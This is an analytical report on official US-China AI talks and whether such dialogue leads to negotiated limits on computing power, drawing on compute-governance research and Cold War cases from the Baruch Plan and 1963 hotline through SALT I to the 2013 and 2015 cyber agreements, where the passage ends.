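# Official AI talks between major powers and their relation to negotiated limits on computing power

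## How official talks on AI differ from negotiation over compute limits

The United States and China have held official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a standing dialogue and on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the dialogue under its American name. Neither agreement covers the amount of computing power that either country may build or use. A negotiation over compute limits would address how much computing power each side may own or run, how to count it, and how each side would check on the other. No public sign of such a negotiation had appeared by early December 2026. Whether talks of the existing kind tend to lead to limits is an old question in arms control, and people who have taken part in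 such talks disagree about the answer.

### What the words mean

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal values, and inference is running the finished model to answer a question. Analysts measure compute by counting either hardware or the work it does. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) with the same computing power. They count work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by an outside estimate.

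A simple product connects the two measures:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts the H100's peak at 990 trillion operations per second and assumes that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days, and 10,000 would take about 13 months.

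A compute limit can cap the number of chips, the number of operations used in a training run, or both. A cap on chips slows a very large run but does not forbid it. A cap on operations forbids the run but leaves the chips available to anyone who decides to cheat. One draft text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

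In official dialogue, government representatives exchange views and may agree on a statement or a phone line, but they do not set binding limits. Track-two talks bring together scholars, former officials and company staff who do not speak for their governments and can propose ideas that a serving diplomat could not. The standard example is the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 onwards. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, lowers the risk that one side misreads the other, and neither side gives up anything it had. In an arms-control negotiation, delegations with a mandate bargain over a text that limits what states may hold, build or do.

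In practice the same officials may do several of these things in one week, and a dialogue can itself serve as a confidence-building measure. A text limits compute if, when both sides keep to it, at least one has less computing power than it would otherwise have had. A ceiling on chips would do this, unlike a hotline. An export control, which is a state's own rule on what its companies may supply abroad, also leaves the other side with less, but the other side never agreed to it.

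### Talking and bargaining, side by side

| | Official dialogue on AI | Negotiation over compute limits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn how the other government sees the risks, and to avoid misreading it in a crisis | To fix a ceiling on what each side may own or run |
| Who attends, with what mandate | Diplomats and technical officials with authority to exchange views and perhaps to settle a statement or a channel | Delegations with instructions to bargain over numbers, which defence, intelligence and trade officials at home have argued over first |
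| What is on the table | Incidents, safety practices, each side's assessment of the risks | Chip stocks, the size of training runs, data centres, exemptions |
| Text produced | Often a separate statement from each capital; at most a short joint text or the terms of a channel | One agreed text with definitions, numbers, a duration and an exit clause |
| Counting rules | No need for any | Indispensable: which chips count, whose they are, how to convert between types |
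| Verification | None, beyond seeing whether the other side turns up and answers | Inspections, declarations, technical monitoring or some mix of them |
| Domestic approval | A decision by the executive | Often the legislature: a US treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies |
| Cost of walking away | A cancelled meeting and some bad press | Before signature, a rival with no ceiling; afterwards, a race from wherever the limit had held both sides |

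Two governments can hold talks on AI for years without agreeing on what to call the subject, but they could not run a limit on computing power that way. In the latest round, each government described the outcome of the September summit in its own words. China's foreign ministry, whose account Mint's *US-China AI hotline* carried, said only that it "respects" Washington's choice of the term "super intelligence". A limit contains a number, so someone has to count what it covers, and the other side will want to check the count.

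Negotiators of a compute limit would probably spend most of their effort on the rule for counting computing power, which does not come up in a dialogue. They would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts against the United States, and whether chips that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia count against China or against whoever owns them. They could also disagree about the unit. Sastry and colleagues list several specifications for grading a chip: operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips. Two chips rated for the same number of operations per second can do quite different amounts of useful work if one is often waiting for memory. A delegation whose domestic chips had weak memory would want them to count for less, while the other delegation would want to count only operations per second.

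The last row of the table does not show that an agreement can weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the paper's worked example, the two can sustain cooperation through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on one set of assumptions and are not a basis for planning. The mechanism matters more than the figures because it is a reason to limit hardware in particular. A ceiling on chips would address the growth in compute that weakens the pause's safeguards.

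### Why compute, and why not algorithms or data

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, and need skilled people to combine them. In principle a treaty could limit any of these, but almost every proposal targets compute. Later writers still start from Sastry and colleagues' argument for that choice, whether they build on it or attack it.

One argument for limiting computing power rather than data or algorithms is that data and algorithms are information. Anyone with a copy can make another for free and keep the original. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Under a limit on algorithms, each government would have to show that its engineers do not know something, and I doubt any inspector could confirm that. People are also hard to limit, because such limits would conflict with civil liberties and nobody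 has a good way to measure talent.

Chips are physical objects that can be detected, withheld and counted. A large stock is detectable because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and networking, and they sit in buildings with power lines and permits. Chips can be withheld because whoever holds one can disconnect everybody else, and a chip that is busy with one calculation is not free for another. Very few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues also estimated that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a limit could leave practically all other computing alone.

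Sastry and colleagues also compare the inputs to AI. They rate compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate algorithms "low" on the first two, and data only slightly better. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and are not based on measurement. The researchers also concede that they focus on deep learning, an especially compute-hungry branch of AI, which biases the analysis towards finding compute important. That focus seems fair to me for the systems that governments worry about, but the argument then depends on how closely large amounts of compute are linked to dangerous capability.

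### What later work disputes

Most of the criticism concerns the link between the amount of compute and the risk. No one seriously disputes that chips or operations can be counted. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail.

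Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gave the objection a more exact form. Developers had begun to get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Ord offers a rule of thumb for what this is worth, in powers of ten:

effective scale = scale of training + 0.7 × increase in inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference, or four powers of ten, it performs about as well as one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOP would not have covered this model, because its training used only a tenth of that amount. Ord adds that many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't improve performance, but he also saw the laboratories quickly moving those plateaus further out.

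*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that counting inference as well would only delay the point at which a compute limit stops working, because better algorithms also reduce the inference a given capability needs. A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶, so a threshold meant for a handful of systems would apply to many more.

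Most of these critics were writing about domestic regulation, above all the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on a developer when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such a threshold as a first filter that is easy to apply before a model is built and can be followed by closer tests of capability. This defence holds up reasonably well for domestic regulation, but it is harder to apply to a treaty. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year. A regulator can do that on its own, but two rival governments would have to renegotiate each time or give the power to a joint body that both trusted.

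The inference objection, however, is much weaker against a cap on chips. Training and inference use largely the same hardware, so a country with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between them. I think this is the best reason to limit hardware rather than the size of training runs, though it rarely comes up in the debate over thresholds.

A limit on hardware depends on being able to find the hardware, and whether that will remain possible is disputed. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe training methods that need far less communication between chips, so that one run can be spread over several sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, relays their report that start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) across continents, and thinks that frontier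 training could become less visible within a decade if the trend continues. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, and Kryś and colleagues think it unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Sastry and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They grant that any given level of capability takes less compute every year, but answer that whoever has the most compute will still reach the highest level, as long as using more compute keeps producing better models. A treaty between the two leading powers would be concerned with the highest level, so their answer seems to me a good one for now, though nobody knows how long it will hold.

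Ansari also disputes how long the supply chain will remain so concentrated. The technical tools a treaty would most need are the least developed, and he estimates that building and installing them would take about as long as manufacturing will stay concentrated. Sastry and colleagues had themselves warned that denying chips to China would give it stronger reasons to build its own supply chain. An agreement between two willing parties can survive this better than an export control can, since it does not rely on denial, but inspectors would then have to monitor two supply chains instead of one.

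### Stepping stone or substitute

There are two rival accounts of what official talks do to the prospects for a limit.

Under the stepping-stone hypothesis, talks make limits more likely. Officials get to know their counterparts and develop a shared vocabulary, and keeping small promises makes larger ones conceivable. In arms-control scholarship, Emanuel Adler's "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992) makes a version of this argument, tracing how American strategists' ideas about stable deterrence reached their Soviet counterparts and ended up in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In AI policy, the clearest proponent is Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, who told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the November 2024 accord on keeping AI out of nuclear command was "a breaking of the seal". Melanie Sisson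 of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the milder claim to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

Under the substitute hypothesis, talks take the place of limits. When alarm about a technology grows, governments need to be seen responding, and a dialogue lets them do so without giving anything up. The alarm then subsides while the build-up continues. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks for more than a decade, made a similar argument in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), that the superpowers kept negotiating and signed agreements at the margins while both went on arming.

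I know of no one in AI policy who has put the substitute hypothesis as bluntly as Myrdal did. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes nearest. He thinks the thin results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he does not accuse anyone of using the talks as a decoy, and he sees some value in them as a confidence-building measure.

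Sullivan helped bring about the accord he praises, so he could be expected to think well of it. In the same interview, he also said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. If he is right, goodwill from a narrow accord might carry over to the next narrow accord but not to a cap on chips, which China would be accepting while it trails the United States.

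Both hypotheses may also overstate the effect of talks. In Gan's model, two rivals can keep up a pause if each gains at least as much from it as it costs to monitor the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. That condition does not include trust or vocabulary. Sastry and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman among others, describe a related difficulty, which is that a state wants checks that can catch cheating without exposing its own secrets. If these are the real obstacles, talks matter only when they change one of them, for example by letting engineers from both sides work on an inspection method. Otherwise, talks and limits would tend to appear together only because good relations make both easier, and a historian could easily mistake one for the cause of the other.

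### Seven cases, and no success rate

Seven cases are relevant to the choice between these accounts. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed to numerical limits on missiles within nine years. The cyber agreements of 2013 and 2015 only set up communication channels. China has refused any numerical limits on its nuclear weapons. The AI cases are the 2024 Geneva talks together with the later statement in Lima, the 2026 dialogue, the American export controls on chips, and the draft agreements that researchers have written without a government mandate. The last two are not dialogues and are included for contrast. Export controls restrict compute without the other side's consent, and the drafts show what a negotiated text would have to contain.

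Counting how many of these cases "worked" would be a mistake, because they were chosen to include different outcomes, which fixes the proportion of successes in advance. There are few cases, and two have no outcome yet. The cases are also not independent, because officials who design a channel for AI incidents have the nuclear hotline in mind.

Successful talks also get more attention, which makes the problem worse. Suppose governments had opened twenty dialogues on dangerous technologies and two had led to limits, a rate of one in ten. Historians write at length about both successes, but perhaps only two of the eighteen failures get a book. A reader of that literature finds four cases, two of them successes, and concludes that talks lead to limits half the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias, which favours the stepping-stone hypothesis.

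A handful of cases can show how talks affected negotiation over limits, if they did. If talks are a stepping stone to limits, the people who took part in them should turn up again in the negotiation, and definitions from the early meetings should reappear in the later text. If talks are a substitute for limits, there should be a proposal for limits that had support before the talks began and lost it afterwards, ideally with an official on record saying that the talks had made it unnecessary. If talks matter little either way, limits should come when there is a way to check compliance, regardless of what was said in the talks.

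## The United States and the Soviet Union, from the 1963 hotline to the 1972 missile limits

People most often cite the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of talks leading to limits. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In May 1972, they signed one agreement that limited long-range missiles and another that limited defences against them. Much else changed in the nine years between. The two governments had also failed once before to agree on limits, when only one of them had the bomb.

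### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of atomic work itself, since people who only inspected the work would not know enough to recognise a threat. The plan depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and its drafters did not mention penalties, to avoid suggesting mistrust. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added penalties and insisted that no member of the Security Council be able to veto them, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead.

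Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show how closely Stalin followed the argument that autumn. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly attacked the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. A scientific adviser privately warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

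The Baruch Plan is often cited as a warning against proposing limits before the two sides have a working relationship, but its failure seems to owe more to Stalin's determination to have a bomb. The two countries had been allies until the year before the plan, and their delegates spent six months arguing about it in person. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the plan would have stopped him while the Americans still had theirs. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones. A hotline would probably not have changed this.

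### A hotline and a partial test ban

Proposals for preventing an accidental war existed for almost a decade before the two governments agreed on one. In 1954, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (2021). Experts met in Geneva in 1958 but reached no conclusive result. By the summer of 1962, both governments wanted better communication between their leaders, but they had put the idea into rival drafts for complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its package.

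After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States suggested to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that such measures be adopted one at a time. American and Soviet representatives signed the hotline memorandum there on 20 June 1963.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, so the United States gave the Soviet Union four sets of English teleprinters and received four Russian sets in return. The memorandum establishing the line specifies which country pays for each stretch of cable, but it sets no limits on weapons. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

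On the day the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, already called the link a first step and hoped for "more encompassing measures". One followed within weeks. On 25 July, after 12 days of negotiation in Moscow, the two sides agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain on 5 August. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe it as the first agreement negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between the two countries.

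The hotline probably had little to do with the success of the test ban talks. The talks had started in 1958, and Soviet leaders had objected to foreign inspectors on their soil. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the breakthrough to a narrower text that left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections.

The test ban also gives some support to the substitute hypothesis, because a small limit took the place of a larger one. According to the National Archives, radioactive fallout had done much to make testing a public issue. The treaty dealt with most of the fallout, but the two countries kept testing underground, and did so more than before, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. A treaty against all nuclear tests did not come until 1996, and the United States has not ratified it.

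### From Glassboro to Helsinki

In January 1964, the United States returned to the Geneva committee and proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of both sides' strategic offensive and defensive weapons. Nothing came of the proposal, according to the State Department narrative reprinted in Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007). Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and any goodwill from the hotline soon faded. According to the Office of the Historian, which publishes the State Department's diplomatic records, relations deteriorated during 1965 over the war in Vietnam and then nearly froze for most of two years.

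The subject came up again because of missile defence. By 1966, the Soviet Union had begun to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and American engineers were working on their own. If one side can shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other has a reason to build more so that enough get through. Both sides then have larger arsenals, and neither is safer. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

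At Glassboro, President Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back on missile defence to leave time for talks, and asked again when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kosygin objected that the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems. He also wanted to discuss the Middle East and Vietnam first, according to Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Read seems to have written that paper after a February 1968 National Security Council meeting where officials, eight months after the summit, were still discussing what Kosygin had actually agreed to.

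In September 1967, the United States announced a "thin" ABM system, mainly to defend against a possible attack by China, which still refuses numerical limits on its own nuclear weapons. On 1 July 1968, Johnson announced that Moscow had agreed to talks on both missiles and missile defences. On 20 August, just before the two governments were due to announce a date for the talks, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place. The Soviet foreign ministry renewed the offer on 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon took office. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

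Historians differ on why Moscow waited until 1968 to agree to arms talks. The Office of the Historian says Soviet leaders delayed by tying the talks to settlements in the Middle East and Vietnam. The reference article *SALT Treaties* links the Soviet change of mind in May 1968 to the numerical balance of strategic forces. The second explanation fits the timing better, since neither conflict had ended when Moscow agreed to talk, but it is not conclusive, because peace talks on Vietnam had also opened in Paris that May. If the balance of forces was the main reason, more diplomacy in 1965 or 1966 would not have brought the talks forward by much.

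### Two and a half years of bargaining

The first session in Helsinki lasted five weeks and resembled the AI talks held so far. Delegates explained their views in private and learned which questions the other side would raise. Unlike the AI talks, the session had limits as its declared subject. The main negotiation followed in Vienna in April 1970.

The delegations then disagreed about which weapons were "strategic". The Soviet side wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other country's territory, which would have included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but left out Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The American side wanted to count only intercontinental systems, because its bombers in Europe were there to protect allies.

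The Soviet position on missile defence also reversed. In 1967, Kosygin had refused to discuss defensive systems alone, but in December 1970 Moscow formally proposed an agreement limited to them, with offensive missiles to come later. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, Moscow wanted a deal that would restrain the more ambitious American ABM programme while the Soviet missile build-up continued. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on limiting offensive and defensive systems together.

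Kissinger broke the deadlock in secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971, he proposed an ABM agreement together with a freeze on new intercontinental missiles. Moscow accepted the outline in late April, and the two governments announced it on 20 May. Neither the secretary of state nor Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT, had known about the secret talks. Smith learned of the deal the day before the announcement.

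Even then, the two sides argued over individual words. Kissinger wanted the Soviet letter to include "simultaneously" so that the missile freeze would not be left until after the ABM treaty. Dobrynin replied that the letter already implied this, and that going back to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, would cause delay and bad feeling. After the announcement, Kissinger found that the Russian version had "treaty" where the English had "agreement", and Dobrynin agreed to a press release confirming the English text. Within days, Soviet negotiators in Vienna said they would discuss the freeze only after finishing the ABM agreement.

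### What the two agreements allowed

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both texts in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, covered launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

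| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at signature, built or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Highest permitted number of SLBM launchers | 710, on 44 submarines | 950, on 62 submarines |
| Missile-defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors and launchers at each site | 100 of each | 100 of each |
| Heavy bombers | No limit | No limit |
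| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

To reach the higher submarine figures, each side had to scrap an older launcher for every new one. The United States could go from 656 to 710 submarine launchers only by giving up 54 old ICBM launchers, so its total would stay at 1,710.

The text reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021) contains numbers for submarines but none for ICBMs. Each side promised not to start building any more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The figure of 1,618 for the Soviet total is an American estimate, and the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* puts it at 1,607. Because the agreement was a freeze, the two governments could agree to stop building without first agreeing on how many launchers each had built. A numerical ceiling on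 chips would require them to agree on existing totals first.

Missile defence needed more elaborate rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* permits one site around the capital and one around a field of ICBMs, at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the two could not grow into a national defence. A protocol of 1974 reduced this to one site each. Radars were the difficult part, because their number reveals little about what they can do. The negotiators used a formula:

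potential of a radar = average power emitted (watts) × area of its antenna (square metres)

Neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential (mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters) above three million, with certain exceptions, including radars that track objects in space. This limit is the closest equivalent in either agreement to a threshold on chip performance. According to the treaty's official history, it required extensive and complex technical negotiations.

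The ABM Treaty almost certainly kept the United States from building more missile defences, since the full American programme envisaged 12 complexes and the treaty allowed two sites. The Interim Agreement did not leave the United States with fewer launchers, because the country had added no missiles since 1967. The Soviet Union had been deploying some 200 ICBMs a year and could no longer start new silos. Any estimate of how many more it would have built without the agreement is guesswork.

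### Counting launchers and missing warheads

The negotiators counted launchers because each side could see the other's. Missile silos are large and take a long time to dig, so satellites can find them. Both agreements rely for verification on "national technical means", a term that includes spy satellites without naming them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), satellite imaging took the place of on-site inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

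A satellite could not see how many warheads sat on top of a missile. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. By the late 1970s, 550 of its ICBMs carried three warheads each, and 496 of its submarine launchers held missiles with about ten each. If every other missile is counted as one warhead, the total is:

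550 × 3 + 496 × 10 + 664 × 1 = 7,274 warheads

The United States then had more than four times as many warheads as launchers, which still numbered 1,710. The Soviet Union followed with MIRVs of its own. Better algorithms could similarly weaken a fixed ceiling on chips by getting more capability out of each one.

Figures for whole stockpiles also include bombs and short-range weapons. TheCollector's *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat of* estimates that there were 10,538 Soviet weapons in 1969. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, in their 2010 inventory for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the Soviet stockpile at about 11,600 in 1970 and 30,000 in 1980. The American stockpile fell over the same decade from about 26,000 to 24,000. It fell even though the number of missile warheads grew, because the United States was retiring older short-range and air-defence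 weapons.

The gap in the counting rule was deliberate. Garrity and Mahan report that some American officials and outside experts argued for a complete ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but that Nixon and Kissinger rejected it. The United States was ahead in the technology and saw MIRVs as an answer to the larger number of Soviet missiles. The delay after the invasion of Czechoslovakia probably also made a ban harder. The United States had first flight-tested its MIRVs in August 1968, days before the invasion, and the programme was well advanced by the time the delegations met in Helsinki.

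The 1972 agreement left out other limits because the two sides could not agree on them. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, which would be hard to count by satellite, but dropped the demand six days before the signing. The two sides never settled what made a missile "heavy", so the United States published its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Both sides did agree not to enlarge silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. When the Americans raised silo modification at the Moscow summit, Brezhnev answered, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes", according to a transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2010).

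The unequal totals annoyed several US senators, even though the United States led in bombers and warheads. Congress approved the Interim Agreement but demanded that any later one give the two countries roughly equal numbers. The follow-on treaty took another seven years to negotiate.

### Why limits became possible

Rough parity seems to have mattered most in making missile limits possible. When SALT opened, the Soviet Union had around 1,000 ICBMs and the United States had 1,054. A limit in 1946 would have kept the Soviet Union permanently inferior. By 1972, it could accept a freeze that left it ahead in launchers while the United States kept its lead in warheads and bombers, so each government could tell its generals that it had come out ahead.

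Satellites made it possible to check such a bargain, but they do not explain its timing, since the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit since 1960, three years before the hotline. They do explain much of what the agreements covered. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, for which the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, and the 1972 agreement limited launchers, not warheads. In July 1969, four months before the talks began, Nixon's staff created a Verification Panel to study whether the United States could monitor an agreement. The panel met nearly fifty times, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume on SALT.

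Limiting missile defence would save both sides money, and each had a programme it could trade. At Glassboro, Johnson had argued that an ABM agreement would at least prevent an increase in military budgets. By 1971, Congress was reluctant to pay for the American system, and Nixon worried that senators would cut it before he could bargain it away. Soviet leaders had good reason to want the American programme stopped, because it was, at least on paper, much more capable than theirs.

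Politics also influenced Nixon's approach to SALT. His secret taping system recorded about 100 conversations on the talks between February and May 1971, and in many of them he worried about who would get the credit. He often referred to the political capital Kennedy had gained from the test ban, although he and Kissinger thought little of the ban as strategy. "In terms of our public relations, we can use something like this", he said of a possible agreement. Garrity and Mahan conclude that the White House treated SALT as a tactical part of détente, its policy of easing tension with Moscow, and hoped to give Soviet leaders a stake in good relations.

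The Arms Control Association, whose board Smith joined after leaving the government, reverses the causation, saying that the agreements slowed the arms race and opened the period of détente. Both accounts can be partly true, but if détente produced SALT, an agreement of this kind needs two governments that already want better relations, whereas if SALT produced détente, rivals could start with the agreement. The documents better support the view that détente produced SALT. However, Mahan compiled the State Department's volume on SALT as well as writing the essay with Garrity, so the fact that the two sources agree is weaker evidence than it seems. Both also rely heavily on the tapes, on which Nixon and Kissinger naturally appear at the centre of everything, though Mahan tried to offset this in the State Department volume by adding records from Smith's agency.

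### From the hotline to the limits

Eight years and eleven months passed between the hotline and the missile limits, and it is hard to find a connection between them. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the hotline memorandum, while Smith and Vladimir Semenov led the delegations at SALT. Kissinger, who struck the central bargain at SALT, was a Harvard professor in 1963. Gromyko took part throughout, but he had also taken part in the failed talks of 1946. The hotline memorandum did not supply definitions for the later texts either, because it did not involve counting anything.

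The influence is easier to trace in the opposite direction, since bargaining over limits produced confidence-building measures in 1971. That year, the SALT negotiators also discussed a better hotline and measures against accidental war. The Soviet side wanted to sign these separately. Nixon and Kissinger first meant to keep them for the final package but then agreed to sign them earlier, and the two governments concluded both agreements before the year ended.

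The conversations about missile defence make a better case for talks. McNamara lectured a puzzled Kosygin in 1967, and five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty built on the idea he had been explaining. This sequence fits Emanuel Adler's argument that American strategic ideas reached Soviet officials, but it also fits Garrity and Mahan's less generous explanation that Moscow wanted to stop a superior American system. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep its defences around Moscow, so Soviet officials could accept it without changing their views much. Soviet planning papers from 1968 to 1970 could help decide between these explanations if they showed officials arguing that missile defences, including their own, were dangerous in principle.

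In 1966, three years after the hotline was set up, an observer would have had little reason to see it as a step towards limits on missiles. Relations were nearly frozen, the American proposal for a missile freeze had produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union was deploying missile defences. By 1972 the same observer could have called the hotline the first step towards limits, although the hotline itself had changed little.

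## The cyber agreements of 2013 and 2015, which set up channels but no limits

Cyber diplomacy is in one respect a closer precedent for AI than missile diplomacy, because it deals with software, which satellites cannot photograph. In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on ways to warn each other about cyber incidents. In September 2015, the United States and China promised not to hack companies for commercial gain. Neither agreement restricted what the signatories could build, and no limit on cyber weapons has followed.

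### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

The White House's *FACT SHEET* of 17 June 2013 describes three channels between the United States and Russia. The two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help defend networks, would regularly exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. For formal inquiries, the governments would use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link set up in 1987 and staffed around the clock at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry. In a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a new voice line, added to the hotline system that dates from 1963.

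The package also included a working group to assess new threats and propose further joint measures. This group was the part of the package most likely to lead to a larger agreement. It first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

Russia annexed Crimea less than four months later. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported at the time that the working group belonged to a presidential commission with 21 such groups, and that Washington had told Moscow it would skip the only two meetings scheduled. Chernenko (2018), a Russian journalist who follows cyber diplomacy, writes that the cyber group disappeared along with the whole commission, while the three channels survived. Officials kept meeting informally, without a mandate or concrete results.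 In July 2017, Presidents Trump and Putin announced a plan for regular consultations, which Washington dropped two days later. In February 2018, the American side called off the informal talks too.

The United States used the risk reduction link in the autumn of 2016, over Russian interference in its presidential election. Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and on 7 October his national security adviser, Susan Rice, had given the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin. Rice told the Senate Intelligence Committee that using the link was not meant as an escalation. It was a response to Russian officials' frequent complaints that Washington was not going through the standard official channels.

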